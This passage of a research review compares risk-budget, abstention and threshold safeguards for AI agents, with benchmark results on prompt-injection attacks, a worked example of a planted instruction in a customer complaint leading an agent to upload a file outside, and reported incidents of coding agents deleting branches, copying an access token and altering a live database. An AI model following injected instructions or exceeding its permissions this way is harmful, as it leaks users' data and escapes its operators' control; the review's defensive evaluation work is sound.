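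3. It takes the 11 highest costs and calculates their weighted average, with more weight on the higher ones.
4. If the result is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and its cost comes off the budget. If it exactly equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the run then ends. If it is higher, the system rejects the action and tries another.
5. After three failed retries, the system gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

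The weighted average in step 3 is a spectral risk measure,

M = ∫ σ(u) q(u) du, for u from α to 1,

where q(u) is the cost that a share u of outcomes do not exceed, and the weight σ(u) rises with u. With equal weights, M is the CVaR. TAS uses α = 0.95 and weights proportional to e^u, which grow by only about 5% between 0.95 and 1. In practice, the measure is therefore almost the same as CVaR at the 5% level.

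### One run through the budget

Suppose an agent reads a customer's complaint, saves a note about it and uploads a file. This example counts only the rule-based part of the cost. Reading scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points and saving the note scores 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. An upload to the company's own server scores 6 × 1.8 = 10.8, while an upload to an outside address scores 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 38.9.

The complaint contains an attacker's instruction, and in 10 of the 200 sampled outputs the agent follows it and sends the file outside.

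| Step | Score of the worst outcomes | Budget left before | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the complaint | 0.4 | 20 | Allow |
| Save a note | 2.6 | 19.6 | Allow |
| Upload the file | 36.4 | 17.0 | Reject |

All 200 uploads would use an average of only 12.2 points of the budget, so a check on the average would have allowed the step despite a 5% chance of a leak. If every sampled upload had gone to the company's server, TAS would have allowed the step, leaving 6.2 points, too few for a second upload.

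Pan and colleagues chose a budget of 20 points because it balanced safety and usefulness well in their tests. The points aren't probabilities, so this budget doesn't mean that a certain share of runs will be safe. The rules can also be crude. The name "send_email" contains two warning words, so the rules assign that tool at least 21.6 points, more than the whole budget, even for a message to a colleague. The language model's rating can change the final total.

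Sampling also misses rare outcomes. If an action goes badly one time in 1,000, there is only an 18% chance that any of the 200 samples shows it.

### What the budget achieved

The main tests used Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks on agents. A direct attack delivers the harmful instruction with the user's request, while an indirect attack hides it in a tool's output. The table shows results without a defence and with TAS.

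| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% → 43.50% | 45.50% → 13.95% | 55.50% → 58.25% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50% → 48.35% | 23.75% → 17.05% | 19.75% → 22.00% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% → 40.35% | 62.00% → 45.65% | 80.00% → 79.50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% → 48.40% | 63.15% → 42.25% | 92.00% → 94.75% |

TAS hardly affected normal tasks, but more than 40% of direct attacks on each model in the table still succeeded. It also multiplied computing time by 2.34, mostly because of the sampling.

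Pan and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time. These are averages over the same four models:

| Version | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 45% | 30% |
| No tracking of how risk carries over between steps | 57% | 38% |
| No extra weight on the highest costs | 63% | 39% |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75% | 45% |
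| Ordinary average instead of the worst outcomes | 79% | 47% |
| No shared budget | 86% | 55% |
| No defence | 77% | 49% |

With an ordinary average, the method did about as badly as no defence, which supports looking at the worst outcomes. Removing the weights made direct attacks succeed much more often. This is harder to explain, because the weights differ by at most 5% and removing them should barely change the score.

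On another benchmark, AgentDojo, TAS cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without TAS. Its rate of false alarms is unknown. The paper reports a false positive rate of 36.7%, but this is 100% minus the task completion score, not the share of harmless cases that TAS flagged. The agent with no defence gets 43.3% on the same measure, although it flags nothing.

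The scorer's accuracy matters because the budget limits only the harm that the scorer detects. When the team altered 10% of the scores at random, the success rate of direct attacks rose by less than half a percentage point, and the completion rate for normal tasks fell by about four points. But an attacker would look for actions that the scorer always underrates, rather than rely on random errors. The scorer's prompt also has an optional field for the attacker's goal. If the tests filled it in, they gave the scorer information that wouldn't be available in real use.

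### Telling agents to quit

Telling the agent to stop when it is unsure takes far fewer resources. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), using 12 models and 144 scenarios where the user's request was harmless but vague. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with no instruction to quit picked the first address, while one with detailed instructions stopped and asked which to use.

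Those instructions told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, unless it could take a safe action or safely find out more. Safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Scenarios in which it quit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
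| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but it fell more for some models. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score, while the three Llama models almost never quit and became slightly more helpful. Across the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average and safety rose by 0.64.

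A language model, Qwen3-32B, both simulated the tools and judged the results, so the simulation and the judgments could share the same blind spots. Every scenario was designed to be risky, so the test doesn't measure how often these agents would quit when given clear, ordinary requests. Quitting doesn't guarantee that risk stays within a limit, because the untrusted model decides when to quit.

### Limiting harm over a whole run

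In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) put the decision to stop a run outside the model and calibrated it on past runs. A simple formula scores each proposed action, adding, for example, 0.25 if the action sends something outside the system and another 0.52 if private data would reach it. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the run and hands over to a person or a sandbox.

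The loss is 1 if any listed harm happens before the stop, and 0 otherwise. Stopping earlier cannot increase this loss, so ordinary conformal risk control applies. The budget covers the whole run, however strongly the steps within it depend on each other.

The team replayed 984 AgentDojo runs for each of two small models. They used half the runs to set the threshold and half to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Without a limit, 13.3% of Qwen2.5-14B's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3-14B's included harm. With a budget of 5% per run, the average share of runs with harm fell to 3.5% and 4.1%.

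The agents completed far fewer tasks under this system. Qwen2.5 completed 17% of its tasks without a handover, compared with 44% when nothing could stop it. The system stopped 99% of Qwen3's runs, and Qwen3 completed only 0.2% of its tasks. At a budget of 10%, Qwen2.5 completed 26% and Qwen3 completed 11%.

Limiting the rate of harmful steps made agents look safer than they were. At budgets of 5% and 10%, the measured rate of harmful steps stayed between 2.7% and 4.4%, but 13% to 22% of runs still included harm. A single leak in a 30-step run exposes the data but counts as a harmful-step rate of only 3.3%.

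The same thing can happen within a single action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested limits on the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message. With GPT-4o-mini and an overall budget of 10%, only 2.9% of fields were violations, but the system let through every target field that the attackers had altered. These fields were so few that missing them all still left the total within budget. Setting a separate limit for each type of field blocked them all.

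*G-CARB* used fixed rules to identify harm in its test, and nobody checked those rules against human judgement. The rules would miss private information that the agent had paraphrased. Recording also ended when a run was stopped, so the test would not count damage from a half-finished database migration. In a small live check with Qwen2.5, the system stopped 22 of 48 attacked runs and 7 of 16 normal ones, and harm occurred in one attacked run.

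### Did harm stay within the limit?

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a similar threshold for an agent that operates a phone. One model scores each proposed tap or typed text, and another decides what to do with rejected actions, such as asking the user or telling the agent to reconsider. The limit on harmful actions that went ahead was 5% of all proposed actions. On held-out data, the rate was 2.4%, and the system allowed 90% of all actions.

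In a test of the second model, however, the harmful share at the same threshold was 5.7%, which is over the limit. The share of actions that went ahead also rose, to 93%, so the second model may have let through some actions that the threshold had rejected. If so, an operator has to calibrate the whole system, including what happens after a rejection.

*CORA* also reports a "goal achievement rate" of 80% on harmful phone tasks, compared with 38% for GPT-5. This rate is the share of proposed actions that went ahead, not the share of goals achieved. On those tasks, GPT-5 carried out harmful actions in 0.4% of steps, compared with 4.4% for *CORA*. On 20 ordinary tasks, GPT-5 completed 11, *CORA* completed 8, and the model *CORA* was built on completed 6.

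In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary errors rather than attacks. Their system repairs faults in online services, where a wrong repair can be worse than none. It estimates how far each repair's effects could spread, how hard the repair would be to undo and how uncertain its outcome is, and rejects the repair if any of these is too high. If no repair passes, the system escalates to a person or waits for more evidence.

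In one case, a payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard response was to restart the service, but the system scored the difficulty of undoing a restart at 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. So the system closed the service's connections in an orderly way instead, and the fault was gone in 52 seconds.

The team introduced 11 kinds of fault into a test application with 41 services. The system learned to make decisions from past records and is not a language model, but the comparison included a language model that chose repairs with no risk check.

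| Method | Faults resolved | False repairs | Escalated to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Standard repair for each fault | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risk-limited, limit of 20% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| Risk-limited, limit of 10% | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Risk-limited, limit of 5% | 80.3% | 7.8% | 48.2% |

The false repair rate exceeded both the 10% and the 5% limits. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee. Its training keeps the estimated rate near the limit, but errors in the estimates and unfamiliar faults can push the true rate higher. The share of faults resolved includes those that people fixed after an escalation, so it overstates what the system achieved by itself.

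*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested models that screen for harmful content and found that choosing the threshold that looked best on past data was also unreliable. Thresholds chosen this way exceeded the risk budget on new data 51.7% of the time. Thresholds accepted only after a statistical test exceeded it 7.8% of the time, and by much less. But with a budget of 5%, the method using this test could approve a threshold in only 21.3% of cases.

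### Checks that a good score cannot offset

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for language models that advise the operators of industrial plants. A model might correctly recognize that a reactor is losing cooling but still recommend an action that relies on a faulty sensor or that the model has no authority to order. The test therefore evaluates the recommended action separately from the diagnosis.

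An action has to pass five checks:

- The record of the proposal is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The model understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- Procedures and the model's level of authority permit the action.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

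An action that fails any check gets no overall score, so a high score for usefulness cannot make up for a safety failure. With a shared risk budget, by contrast, a risky step can go ahead if earlier steps used little of it. Holding, checking further and escalating count as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority.

The August 2026 release provides a way to test advice on a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It includes no results for any model, so there is no evidence from it yet about how good the advice is.

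### Tests of a product in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which another model, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic says the accidents that led to it include agents deleting branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, copying an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to change a live database.

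Claude Code goes back to asking the user after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure in its tests, which included a study with 1,053 paid testers and an analysis of real sessions. These tests compare auto mode with people who click through approval requests, and they don't establish a limit on risk.

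Estimates of how much the check misses vary widely. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* cites Anthropic's figure of a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. The article also describes an independent stress test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) went ahead.

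The published rates imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the checking model. Auto mode allows some actions, including edits to files in the project folder, without that model's review. The checking model reviewed the other 64 and wrongly approved them. A better checking model could therefore have prevented only a little over half of the failures. The test deliberately used ambiguous instructions for tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services, so its miss rate may not apply to ordinary work.

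A newer model can be too safe for a test to measure a safeguard's benefit. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) examines whether misleading retry instructions make an agent repeat an action or take an unauthorized one. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 runs correctly, both with and without the safeguard. But the runs used only 24 different tasks, so if each task counts once, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12%.

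### What the tests measured

| Test | Danger | Setting | How the test judged harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Attacks | Simulated tools | Whether the attack succeeded |
| Bonagiri and colleagues | Vague requests | Tools simulated by a language model | Language model |
| Yu and colleagues | Attacks | Mostly replayed runs with simulated tools | Fixed rules |
| Feng and colleagues | Misuse, attacks and mistakes | Phone apps in a sandbox | Human labels and a language model |
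| Dai and colleagues | Wrong repairs | Working software with deliberate faults | Whether the service recovered |
| Stress test of auto mode | Agents exceeding their instructions | Coding agent in test scenarios | Language model, with human checks |

The service repair test measures harm most directly, because it checks whether a service recovers within 60 seconds. None of the tests that set a numerical limit checked that limit in everyday use, where tasks and attackers change.

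The choice of benchmark can affect the measured attack success rate more than the defence does. With GPT-4o and TAS, 40% of direct attacks succeeded on Agent Security Bench, compared with 4% of attacks on AgentDojo. The risk per task also depends on how many tasks someone attacks, so neither figure measures it.
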